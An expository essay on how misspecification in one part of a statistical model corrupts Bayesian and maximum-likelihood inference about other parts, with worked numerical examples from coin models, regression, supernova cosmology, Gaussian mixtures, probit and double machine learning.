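# How misspecification in one part of an environment corrupts learning about the rest

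## What it means for one part of a model to be wrong

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with several possible accounts of how the data arise, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as observations come in. Much of statistics rests on this method and the related method of maximum likelihood, which picks the account that made the observations most probable. The theory of both is simplest when one of the accounts is true. If none is, the model is misspecified. Often only part of the model is wrong. For example, an astronomer may understand one kind of exploding star well and the other kinds badly, but still have to fit a single model to a catalogue that contains them all. Errors in how the model describes the other kinds can then lead the astronomer to wrong conclusions about the well-understood kind.

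### The terms

Here, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over all of the data. The *hypothesis class*, or model, is the set of distributions that the learner considers possible. For a coin, the class might contain two hypotheses, a fair coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 and a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.95. The *prior* is the probability that the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, say one half each. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, so two heads in a row have likelihood 0.25 under the fair coin and about 0.90 under the biased one. The *posterior* is the learner's probability for each hypothesis after seeing the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one. After two heads, the biased coin has posterior probability 0.78.

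*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. Under the 0.95 hypothesis a head costs 0.05 nats and a tail costs 3.00. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log loss on a long run of data is just the total of the losses on its pieces, and Bayes' rule becomes a comparison of totals:

posterior odds of G against H = prior odds × exp(total loss of H − total loss of G)

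A lead of 10 nats is therefore worth a factor of about 22,000.

*KL divergence* is the expected extra log loss from predicting with a given hypothesis instead of the true distribution. If the coin is fair, the expected log loss per toss is 1.52 nats with the 0.95 hypothesis and 0.69 nats with the true distribution, so the divergence is 0.83 nats.

A model is *well specified*, or realizable, if one of its hypotheses is the distribution that generates the data, and *misspecified* if none is. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the same distinction. The two-coin class is well specified if the true coin is fair, and misspecified if the true coin lands heads 70% of the time. When a finite class is misspecified, the posterior still concentrates, under standard conditions, on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (*The Bayesian Way*, 2025).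 Statisticians call that hypothesis's parameter pseudo-true.

Whether that does any harm depends on the case. The introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner who believes that a coin has a fixed bias and that its tosses are independent. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner's forecast settles at one half, which matches the frequency of heads but misses the pattern. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, but that side doesn't come up at all in the next run, which is twice as long.

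### Why the true hypothesis is usually missing

Models are usually misspecified because nobody knows enough to write down the true distribution. Jewson's review starts by noting that analysts increasingly work with high-dimensional or observational data, and that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule are "almost never satisfied in practice". In a model with finitely many parameters, collecting more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't remove the effect of a poor likelihood.

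There is also a reason in principle to expect a model to be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, and that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. Kosoy (2017) reaches the same conclusion in *Forecasting using incomplete models* by considering computation. A forecaster always needs more computation than any hypothesis it consults, so the true hypothesis can be among them only if the environment is simpler than the forecaster. A bigger computer does not solve this problem if it is inside the environment. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) represent the agent as a program running inside a universal computer that is also its environment, and the environment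 has more capacity than the agent however much the agent is scaled up. Diffractor accordingly calls the realizable setting "usually only a toy model" in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* makes the more general claim that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory.

The argument from size has exceptions. One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis with little computation, even when running that hypothesis would take too much. Suppose the hypotheses are two functions that each take a network of points. One returns the size of the largest group in which all points are joined, and the other returns the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are too hard for any efficient learner to compute in general. But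 a learner who can choose the network can submit one in which every point is joined to every other. If the answer is the number of points, the first function is at work, and if the answer is 1, the second is.

Someone replying in the same discussion grants this but calls such cases contrived. They consider it extremely implausible that a class someone can actually write down, and a learner can feasibly learn, would contain an exact description of the real universe. That seems right as a guide to practice. Demski and Garrabrant also concede that a small agent might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Such an agent has the truth in its class but can't get exact predictions from it. For most working statisticians the point is moot, since Jewson's ordinary reason applies long before the limits of computation do.

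### A rule lost with its bundle

The coin examples involve a learner who is wrong about everything there is to predict. Suppose instead that the data come in pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair comes from a process that no hypothesis in the class describes (bits from an encrypted file, for instance), and it is 1 in half of the pairs. The second bit always copies the first. Here are three hypotheses and what they lose on such data, in nats:

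| Hypothesis | Probability that the first bit is 1 | Probability that the second bit copies it | Loss on first bit | Loss on second bit | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.52 | 0.11 | 1.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

A learner starts with only A and B, which have equal prior probability. A contains a good rule for the second bit but a bad account of the first. Its loss on the first bit is 0.05 nats when that bit is 1 and 3.00 nats when it is 0, and each happens half the time. B treats both bits as fair coins and contains no rule. B's loss is still 0.24 nats lower per pair, which over 100 pairs adds up to 24.3 nats, or odds of about 3×10¹⁰ to 1 in favour of B.

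Before any data, the learner gives a probability of 0.70 to the next pair matching, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Ten pairs then arrive, five of them starting with 1. Although all ten match, the learner's probability that the next pair will match falls to 0.53. After 100 matching pairs it is almost exactly 0.50. After 1,000 pairs the odds against A are about 10¹⁰⁵ to 1, so more data only makes the error worse.

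These figures assume that exactly half of the first bits are 1. If the first bits vary like fair coin tosses, about 4 runs in 100 will have a 1 as the first bit in 59 or more of the first hundred pairs, enough to leave A ahead at that point. Runs with A ahead quickly become rare as the number of pairs increases, because B's lead grows in proportion to that number, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

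Adding C to the class removes the failure. C's loss is 0.59 nats per pair lower than B's, so after 100 pairs the odds in its favour are about 3×10²⁵ to 1, and the learner predicts copying with 90% probability. C works because it includes the good rule without the error that causes a large loss, even though C is also false. The second bit copies the first every time, not nine times in ten, and the first bit still comes from a process outside the class.

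A's rule could also have survived without A being right about the first bit. Had A put the probability of a 1 at 0.9 instead of 0.95, it would have lost 1.31 nats per pair and beaten B by odds of about 2,200 to 1 after 100 pairs. The break-even point is near 0.916. Just below it the learner learns to copy, and just above it the learner learns not to, even though the second bit and every hypothesis's predictions about it stay the same.

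### Why the whole hypothesis stands or falls together

Bayes' rule uses only a hypothesis's total loss. If a hypothesis gains 0.59 nats on one bit and loses 0.83 on another, only the net loss of 0.24 nats affects the update. Because the bits aren't scored separately, the learner can't keep one half of A and discard the other.

This is consistent with the best-known guarantee for Bayesian learners when the truth is missing from their hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in each one. If an expert starts with prior probability π, the learner's total log loss never exceeds that expert's by more than ln(1/π). In the example this is 0.69 nats over the whole sequence, however long it is. The guarantee holds against both A and B, even though the learner keeps giving a probability of 50% to something that happens every time.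 It bounds the loss summed over all the bits, so it doesn't ensure good predictions of the second bit. Demski and Garrabrant list poor calibration among the problems that remain without realizability, along with a posterior that oscillates forever and bad estimates of averages and hidden variables.

Scientists do not usually hold theories to this standard. The forum post *towards a formal scientific epistemology* observes that a scientific theory may concentrate on a few surprising predictions and leave the rest alone. One commenter's example is the law of conservation of energy, which does not give the half-life of tritium, and no physicist counts that against it. A Bayesian hypothesis, however, has to make predictions about all the data. Kosoy points out in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that any single distribution, including an average over many, makes concrete predictions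 even about bits the learner knows nothing about. Both Kosoy and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) use a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before as the standard test of whether a learner can cope with such bits.

A fair coin is not always a safe way for a hypothesis to express ignorance. It worked for C because the first bit happened to be 1 half the time. If that bit were 1 in 99 pairs out of 100, a rival with the right frequency for the first bit and a coin toss for the second would lose 0.75 nats a pair against 0.80 for C, and the learner would throw out the copying rule again.

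Most real models have adjustable parameters rather than two or three fixed hypotheses, and an error in one part of such a model tends to distort the parameter estimates. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from cosmology. Astronomers use type Ia supernovae to measure distances and, from these, the expansion history of the universe. Confirming a supernova's type takes a spectrum, and in current and coming surveys only about 1% of objects will get one. For the rest, astronomers must infer the type from brightness in a few broad colour bands, and the sample will contain other kinds of transient whose rates and brightness are hard to model. Existing analyses commonly describe this mix of other transients with a simple formula.

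An error in that formula can affect the cosmological estimates in two ways. The probability that an object is a type Ia depends on how well every population's model fits it, so a bad model of the contaminants changes how the type Ia objects are classified. And where populations share parameters, the contaminants directly affect the estimates of those parameters, even if every label is known. Autenrieth and colleagues point to similar difficulties in ecology, where confusing similar species affects abundance estimates, and in seismology and single-cell genomics.

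### What a practitioner has to find out

In the two-bit example, we knew the true distribution and could find the answer with a few lines of arithmetic. With real data, an analyst must first work out which hypothesis the learner will end up with when the class is large and does not contain the truth. The analyst also needs to know whether the two parts of the model share enough for an error in one to affect the part that matters, and whether the posterior converges at all. Because the analyst never sees the true distribution, they also need to know what test would reveal an error and whether it would show which part of the model is wrong.

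The analyst could try several repairs. One is to give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, but the analyst would need to check whether this also works for neural networks. Another is to isolate the suspect part so that it cannot influence the rest. A third is to change the class of hypotheses. The question there is whether it is enough to widen the class, as adding C did, until it includes every hypothesis that a computer could run, or whether it is better to allow hypotheses that make no prediction about the first bit. All of these repairs are harder if the learner also acts, because its choices then affect which data it sees. The analyst also needs to know how strong the evidence is that each repair works.

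## Working out where the learner will end up

The comparison of expected log losses that decided between A and B in the two-bit example also works for much larger classes if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An analyst can't compute those losses without knowing that distribution, so the calculation is mostly useful for working out what the learner would conclude if the model had a particular fault.

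### Why the posterior gathers at one hypothesis

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, use the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only four values for the probability of heads. The KL divergences, in nats per toss, are:

| Probability of heads | KL divergence from the fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
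| 0.9 | 0.511 |

By the law of large numbers, each hypothesis's average log loss per toss approaches its expected value, which is its KL divergence plus 0.693 nats, the expected loss of the true distribution. In the long run, 0.6 therefore has the lowest loss. Its average loss is about 0.067 nats per toss lower than that of the runner-up, 0.3, so the odds in its favour grow exponentially, by about 7% per toss.

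If the learner starts with equal odds and half the tosses are heads, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are about 800 to 1 after 100 tosses and 10²⁹ to 1 after 1,000. As in the two-bit example, chance can reverse the order early on. After 100 tosses, 0.3 is ahead in about 14% of runs, but after 1,000 it is ahead in only about 0.04%. The prior matters even less in the long run, since about 200 extra tosses are enough to overcome starting odds of a million to one against 0.6.

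A model with an adjustable parameter contains infinitely many hypotheses, and the average loss has to approach its expected value for all of them at once. Otherwise, some bad hypothesis could always be ahead by luck. Esponda and Pouzo ensure this by assuming that the parameter lies in a closed and bounded set, that the probabilities vary continuously with it, and that no hypothesis gives far too little probability to things that happen. They also assume that the prior density stays above some positive minimum, so that there is always some prior probability near the best parameters. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of any closed region that excludes the best parameters shrinks exponentially.

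This sharpens a theorem that Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameters that depends on the model, the parameters the prior allows, and the actual distribution of the data. White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the same pseudo-true parameter, so switching from Bayes' rule to maximum likelihood doesn't change where the learner ends up.

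*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. The two main conditions are that the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses whose expected loss is close to the lowest, and that the class is simple enough for the data to separate the best hypothesis from the others. The posterior concentrates on the best hypothesis more slowly when the class is more complex, and may never do so if the conditions fail.

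Berk's set can contain more than one parameter. Suppose the coin is fair and the class contains only 0.25 and 0.75, which have the same KL divergence. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference keeps reaching new highs and new lows, so the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of 0.75 and nearly certain of 0.25.

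Exact ties are rare. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example they call somewhat artificial, in which the true distribution is normal with mean 0 but the class allows only normal distributions with means of at least 1 or at most −1. They also show that a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its hypotheses, has at most one best hypothesis (ignoring differences about events that never happen). Near ties matter more in practice. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, 0.75 is the only best value, but 0.25 is ahead after 10,000 tosses in about 2% of runs.

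### When the best hypothesis is a poor one

The limit theorems guarantee only that the learner finds the best hypothesis in the class by log loss. Suppose y is exactly x², and the learner fits a straight line plus normal noise of fixed variance. Log loss is then a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, so the pseudo-true line is the least-squares line. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. When x is uniform between 0 and c, the covariance is c³/12 and the variance is c²/12, so the slope is c. The learner finds a slope of 1 if x ranges from 0 to 1, and a slope of 2 if it ranges from 0 to 2.

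The least-squares line for y = x² is y = x − 1/6 when the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and 1, and y = 2x − 2/3 when they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The first line has a root-mean-square error of 0.075 on the range it came from, but at x = 2 it gives 1.83 instead of 4. If a learner only needs predictions for x between 0 and 1, adding data from between 1 and 2 raises its error on that range from 0.075 to 0.30. The added points are correct, but they do harm because the learner has to use one line for everything, and a straight line can't fit both halves of the curve. If the learner's actions determine which values of x it sees, they also determine which line it learns.

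A few extreme observations can have a similar effect. Jewson points out that log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so the pseudo-true parameter can be very sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the model. For example, suppose that 99% of measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% are recording errors, all equal to 100. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the best fit has a mean of 1, one standard deviation from the centre of the good data. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 raises the loss on good measurements by half a nat on average but lowers it by 99.5 nats on each error. The log loss of a Laplace distribution grows with the distance from its centre rather than the square of that distance, so its best centre would be the median, about 0.01.

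A learner with a misspecified model can still estimate the quantity of interest correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner who has a flexible prior over curves and wrongly assumes that the errors around the curve are normal. Under their conditions, the learner still recovers the true curve. To tell whether a particular estimate is wrong, then, the analyst has to work out what the best hypothesis implies for the quantity being estimated, because a large KL divergence is not enough to show it.

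### Why posterior intervals have the wrong width

Even when the posterior gathers around a useful value, it may give a misleading impression of how precisely the learner knows it. A one-parameter model is enough to show why. Let θ* be the pseudo-true parameter and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate from n independent observations. The *score* of an observation is the derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to the parameter. At θ* the score averages zero, because θ* minimises the expected log loss. The calculation needs two more quantities:

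V = the second derivative of the expected log loss at θ*

J = the variance of the score at θ*

The scores sum to zero at θ̂. Moving the parameter from θ* to θ̂ lowers their sum by about nV(θ̂ − θ*), so

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (sum of the scores at θ*) / (nV)

The sum has variance nJ. Dividing the sum by nV divides its variance by n²V², so the variance of the estimate is about J/(nV²). With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance* because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

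The width of the posterior comes from a different calculation. Near θ̂ the log-likelihood falls by about nV(θ − θ̂)²/2, as does the log density of a normal distribution with variance 1/(nV). *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that the posterior approaches this normal distribution if the log-likelihood is smooth near a unique best parameter, V is positive, the prior density is continuous and positive at that parameter, and the data can rule out more distant parameters.

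J doesn't appear in the posterior's variance. If the model is well specified, J equals V, and the posterior's variance matches the actual variance of the estimate. Otherwise, the actual variance is J/V times the posterior's.

Suppose the data have variance 4 and the learner, who wants to know the mean, uses a normal model with variance 1. The score is the observation minus the mean, so V is 1 and J is 4. The learner's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, whose standard deviation is 2/√n. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 standard deviations each way and contains the true mean about 67% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the interval and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. Coverage would be about 16% if the data had variance 100, and above 99.9%, with needlessly wide intervals, if the variance were 0.25.

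Letting the learner estimate the variance fixes this example, but it doesn't fix the straight line. When x ranges from 0 to 1, the line's errors are largest at the two ends, where points also have the most influence on the slope. J/V for the slope is 11/7, and nominal 95% intervals cover the pseudo-true slope about 88% of the time. The ratio is 1 for the line's height at the middle of the range, and the intervals there are correct. A learning rate below 1 would widen the posterior, but the correct rate is 7/11 for the slope and 1 for the height. As Jewson notes, a single learning rate can't in general match the sandwich covariance for every parameter.

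A posterior with the wrong width can also lead to worse decisions. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance. For decisions about the pseudo-true parameter, this generally lowers average loss in large samples.

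In the variance-4 example, correcting the posterior reduces the average loss by about a third if each unit an estimate falls below the true mean adds 19 times as much loss as each unit above it. The best estimate is then the posterior's 95th percentile, which is 1.64/√n above the sample mean for the original posterior and 3.29/√n above it for the corrected one. If the loss were squared error, the correction would make no difference, because both posteriors would lead to the same estimate, the sample mean.

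### Whether the pseudo-true parameter is worth learning

The sandwich covariance gives intervals with the right coverage for the pseudo-true parameter, but that parameter may not be the quantity of interest. For example, corrected intervals for the slope of a straight line fitted to y = x² still narrow around 1 or 2, depending on the x values in the data.

One defence is that, by log loss, the pseudo-true hypothesis predicts new data from the same source better than any other in the class. Jewson's review describes the ordinary posterior as the best compromise between low log loss on the data and closeness to the prior, which doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Someone who accepts log loss as the measure of a good fit can therefore accept the posterior too. The prior still needs a new interpretation, because it can't be the probability that each hypothesis is true if the learner knows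 they are all false. Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, addresses this problem and defends the Bayesian update, partly by identifying which parameter values would be of interest under a wrong model.

The two-bit example is a problem for this defence. When the class contains only A and B, B is the pseudo-true hypothesis, but anyone who needs only the second bit would be much better off with A.

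Econometricians have long known that the limit of an estimate, called the pseudo-true value, may not be the parameter of interest. White warned of this, and Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, quote similar warnings from Müller and from Hansen and Lee. They then ask when a Bayesian would treat the pseudo-true value and the parameter of interest as equal. They consider a quantity that has a definite value whether or not the model is right, such as the average effect of a treatment. The model implies more equations than there are unknowns, and because it is wrong, no value satisfies them all. The pseudo-true value in this setting minimises a weighted sum of the squared violations rather than KL divergence. They assume the Bayesian already knows the exact distribution of the data, so sampling error plays no role.

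Within one class of priors, a Bayesian settles on the pseudo-true value only if the prior assumes that the misspecification is vanishingly small and gives extremely little probability to larger errors. A Bayesian with such a prior keeps assuming that the model is as close to right as the data allow, even after the data have shown it to be badly wrong. If the prior instead gives a small, fixed probability to an alternative that allows errors of any size, that alternative will come to dominate the posterior when the data contradict the model, and the Bayesian will remain uncertain about the true value.

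Andrews and colleagues therefore propose an interval for the true value that widens as the violations get larger. Suppose five methods of measuring a treatment effect, each with unlimited data, give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is 3. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it shrinks to the single point 3. The proposed 95% interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96, the same as if the five results were noisy measurements of one quantity.

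The usual alternative is to assume an upper limit on the total squared violation and keep every value consistent with that limit. Andrews and colleagues point out that the resulting range gets narrower as the methods disagree more. With a limit of 20, the range is 3 ± 1.4 for the five results above, but it would be 3 ± 2 if all five results were 3.

Their own interval depends on a strong assumption about the errors. It has the stated coverage on average, judged before seeing the data, for priors that make errors equally likely in every direction after weighting. Under such a prior, an error that shifts all five results together is no more likely than an equally large one that drives them apart. Analysts often have reason to think shared errors are more likely, for instance if all five methods leave out the same variable. The results would then agree closely, and the interval would be narrow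 and centred on the wrong value.

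## Checking whether the fault can spread

Sometimes the structure of a model guarantees that a fault in one part can't affect the quantity of interest, so an analyst who suspects that part doesn't have to work out the pseudo-true parameter for the whole model. Some guarantees protect the whole posterior, some protect only the estimate, and some protect the estimate only when the fault is small.

### When the posterior splits in two

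Suppose the data have two parts, x and y. The model describes x with a parameter a and describes y, given x, with a parameter b. The likelihood is then f(x | a) × g(y | x, b). If the learner's priors for a and b are independent, Bayes' rule gives

posterior of (a, b) ∝ [π(a) f(x | a)] × [π(b) g(y | x, b)]

The learner gets the posterior for b alone by integrating over a. The second bracket doesn't contain a, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining integral is a constant that disappears when the learner rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so the posterior for b is proportional to π(b) g(y | x, b). Replacing f with a much worse model of x doesn't change this posterior, as long as the new model gives the observed x some probability. The argument involves no limits, so it holds for any number of observations.

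The two-bit example fails this test because A and B each tie a rule for the second bit to an account of the first. If the class contained all four combinations of their parts, with independent priors, each matching pair would multiply the odds for the copying rule by 1.8, regardless of the first bits' values. After ten matching pairs, the odds would be 357 to 1.

A and B are an extreme case of dependent priors, since the mixed combinations have prior probability zero and no amount of data can raise it. Milder dependence does less harm. Suppose a and b are both really 0, and the learner's prior gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If a fault makes the learner certain that a is 3, its expectation for b moves to 2.7 before it has any data on b. The estimate of b is still off by 0.93 on average after ten observations of b with noise variance 1, but by only 0.014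 after 1,000.

More data doesn't help when the two parts share a parameter. Suppose two scales weigh the same object equally often and with equal noise, but one reads a unit too high and the model treats both as accurate. The estimate settles half a unit too high, and further weighings only narrow the posterior around the wrong weight. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) reviews methods for models made of linked parts when only some parts are right. These include cut posteriors, which stop the suspect part from influencing the shared parameter.

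Missing data can also link parts that look separate. If x is missing from a record, the likelihood of that record is the average of g(y | x, b) over the x values that f predicts, so it depends on both a and b. The supernova catalogue has this problem because most of its objects have no confirmed type.

Even when the posterior splits, b is protected only from errors in the *model* of x. If g is also wrong, what is learned about b also depends on the actual distribution of x. The learner who fitted a straight line to y = x² needed no model of x, but still found a slope of 1 or 2 depending on which values of x were in the data.

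### A shared noise level

Sharing a parameter can distort the posterior without changing the point estimate. For example, suppose two groups of measurements, A and B, each have n readings and their own mean. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in group A and 10 in group B, but the model uses one noise level for both. The best common variance is the average of the true variances, (0.01 + 100)/2, so the learner infers a standard deviation of about 7.07.

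With a flat prior, the learner estimates A's mean by averaging A's readings. The assumed noise level only rescales the squared errors, so it doesn't change this estimate. But it makes the posterior for A's mean about 71 times too wide, with a standard deviation of 7.07/√n instead of 0.1/√n. The posterior for B's mean is too narrow, so nominal 95% intervals contain the true mean about 83% of the time.

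If A's true mean is 1 and each group has 100 readings, the average of A's readings will usually be within 0.02 of 1. But the learner's 95% interval for A's mean runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, so the learner can't rule out zero. Even if only one reading in a hundred came from group B, the posterior for A's mean would be ten times too wide.

When the prior is informative, the wrong width also makes the estimate wrong. Suppose the learner's prior for A's mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 100 readings, the estimate would average 0.9999 with the right noise level, but it averages 0.67 with the shared one because the learner gives the readings too little weight. Each group needs about 250,000 readings before this distortion is as small as the standard error of A's average. Giving each group its own noise level, with independent priors, removes the problem at any sample size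 because the posterior then splits into a separate part for each group.

The estimate of A's mean also stays accurate only because the learner knows which group each reading came from. In a Gaussian mixture, each observation comes from one of several normal distributions, and the learner has to infer which. *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures* (Serov, Balanov and Bendory, 2026) shows that a wrong noise variance can then corrupt the estimates of the means.

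A case with two equally likely centres, at −1 and 1, shows how. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the learner fits centres at −m and m while assuming a noise variance of τ². Compared with putting both centres at zero, the expected gain in log-likelihood is

E[ln cosh(my/τ²)] − m²/(2τ²)

Since ln cosh(z) is never more than z²/2, the gain is at most (m²/2τ²) × (E[y²]/τ² − 1), where E[y²] = 1 + 4 = 5. If the learner assumes a variance of 5 or more, no separation of the centres does better than zero, and the two groups merge into one. A variance of 5 is a standard deviation of 2.24, only 12% above the true value. Serov and colleagues give the general condition for two symmetric components, which merge once the ratio of assumed to true variance exceeds one plus the signal-to-noise ratio (1/4 in this example).

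Assuming too little noise also biases the centres. As the assumed noise approaches zero, the learner comes to assign each observation wholly to the nearest centre, as *k-means* clustering does. In the example above, the centres then end up at about −1.79 and 1.79. Serov and colleagues showed this effect with ten million very noisy images made from two portraits. Maximum likelihood with the correct variance recovered the portraits, but k-means returned images that looked like noise. When the signal is strong compared with the noise, a moderate error in the variance does little harm.

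### Getting the mean right with the wrong distribution

The average of group A's readings is a special case of a broader result. Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon (1984), in *Pseudo maximum likelihood methods*, showed that some likelihoods find the right mean even when everything else about the distribution is wrong. These likelihoods come from *linear exponential families*, in which the log-probability of y under a hypothesis with mean m has the form

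u(m) + v(y) + w(m) × y

Normal distributions with a fixed variance have this form, as do Poisson distributions (the standard model for counts) and coin tosses.

Suppose the true distribution has mean μ. The expected log-likelihood of m is u(m) + w(m)μ plus a term that doesn't involve m, so the values of m have the same ranking under every true distribution with mean μ. One such distribution is the family's own member with mean μ. When that member is the truth, the best m is μ, because no hypothesis has a lower expected log loss than the truth. So μ is also best under every other true distribution with mean μ. In a regression, the same argument applies at each value of x, so a parameter that gives the right mean at every x minimises the expected loss.

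The form of the likelihood matters. The Laplace distribution isn't in a linear exponential family with respect to its centre, and its best-fitting centre is the median, so a learner using it would get the mean wrong if the errors were skewed.

A companion paper, *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984), applies the result to Poisson models. *Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood*, a post on Stata's blog, fits a Poisson regression to a million simulated outcomes that aren't even whole numbers. The estimates are 0.501, −0.495 and 0.509, close to the true coefficients of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. But the fitted distribution is useful only for the mean. Where the mean is 2.7, for instance, a Poisson variable has a variance of 2.7, but the simulated outcomes have a variance of about 12.7. The analyst would need the sandwich covariance to get correct confidence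 intervals.

Probit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, shows how the result can fail to apply. The model has a hidden score equal to xβ plus normal noise with variance 1, and the outcome is yes when the score is above zero. If the noise actually has standard deviation s(x), the probability of yes is Φ(xβ/s(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A yes-or-no outcome belongs to a linear exponential family, but its mean is the probability of yes, which depends on the noise level, so a learner who gets the noise wrong also gets the mean wrong.

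Suppose the hidden score has a mean of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1 when x is 1, and that both are 2 when x is 2. The probability of yes is 84% in both cases. A probit model with an intercept fits these probabilities perfectly with a slope of zero, so the learner concludes that x has no effect on the hidden score, though the true slope is 1.

With more values of x, the predicted probabilities can be wrong as well. Stata ran 2,000 simulations with 10,000 observations each. One continuous variable had a true average effect of −0.210 on the probability of yes, but ordinary probit estimated it at −0.099. Even with sandwich standard errors, a test that should reject the true value 5% of the time rejected it every time. A probit model that allowed the variance to change estimated the effect at −0.210.

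In the same simulations, the model estimated the effects of a categorical variable almost correctly, for example as −0.193 instead of −0.190. This is probably because the model had a separate parameter for each category and the categories were independent of the other variables, so the fit could roughly match the frequency of yes in each category. So knowing that a probit model has the wrong variance isn't enough to tell which of its estimates are wrong.

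### Estimates that barely react to small faults

Analysts often need a *nuisance*, a part of the model that matters only because the quantity of interest can't be estimated without it. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, use a study of the online job platform MTurk. The quantity of interest is θ, the effect of a task's reward D on the time Y that it takes to find a worker (both in logarithms). The nature of the task, X, influences both:

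Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = r(X) + V

U and V are noise terms that average zero for any value of X, and U also averages zero for any value of D. The nuisance functions are g and r, and nobody has a trustworthy formula for either because X includes the text of the task description.

The obvious way to estimate θ is to estimate g, subtract it from Y and regress the result on D, which chooses θ so that (Y − θD − g(X)) × D averages zero. If the estimate of g is too high by h(X), that average shifts by −E[h(X)D], which is generally not zero. The error in θ is then proportional to the error in g.

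We now replace the final D with D − r(X), the part of the reward that the task's nature doesn't predict. When g and r are both correct, the product is U × V. An error h(X) in g shifts its average by −E[h(X)V], which is zero because V averages zero at every X. An error k(X) in r shifts it by −E[k(X)U], which is also zero. The average can shift only when both functions are wrong, and it then shifts by E[h(X)k(X)], the average product of the two errors.

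An estimating equation whose average has zero derivative with respect to the nuisance, at the true values, is called *Neyman orthogonal*. Small errors in the nuisance then affect the target only through their squares and products. Suppose that X, U and V are independent with variance 1, that g(X) and r(X) both equal X, and that the analyst's estimates of g and r are too small by the same percentage. The errors in θ with unlimited data are:

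| Error in g and r | Error in θ, obvious approach | Error in θ, orthogonal approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The orthogonal approach is fifty times better when the nuisances are nearly right, but no better when they are completely wrong. It gives the exact answer if either g or r is right. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) simulated a similar problem in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, using random forests (averages of many decision trees) to learn the nuisances. The obvious estimate was badly biased, while the orthogonal one was approximately unbiased.

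The analyst also splits the data, because a flexible method can fit the noise in the same observations used to estimate θ. The analyst learns the nuisances on one half and estimates θ on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

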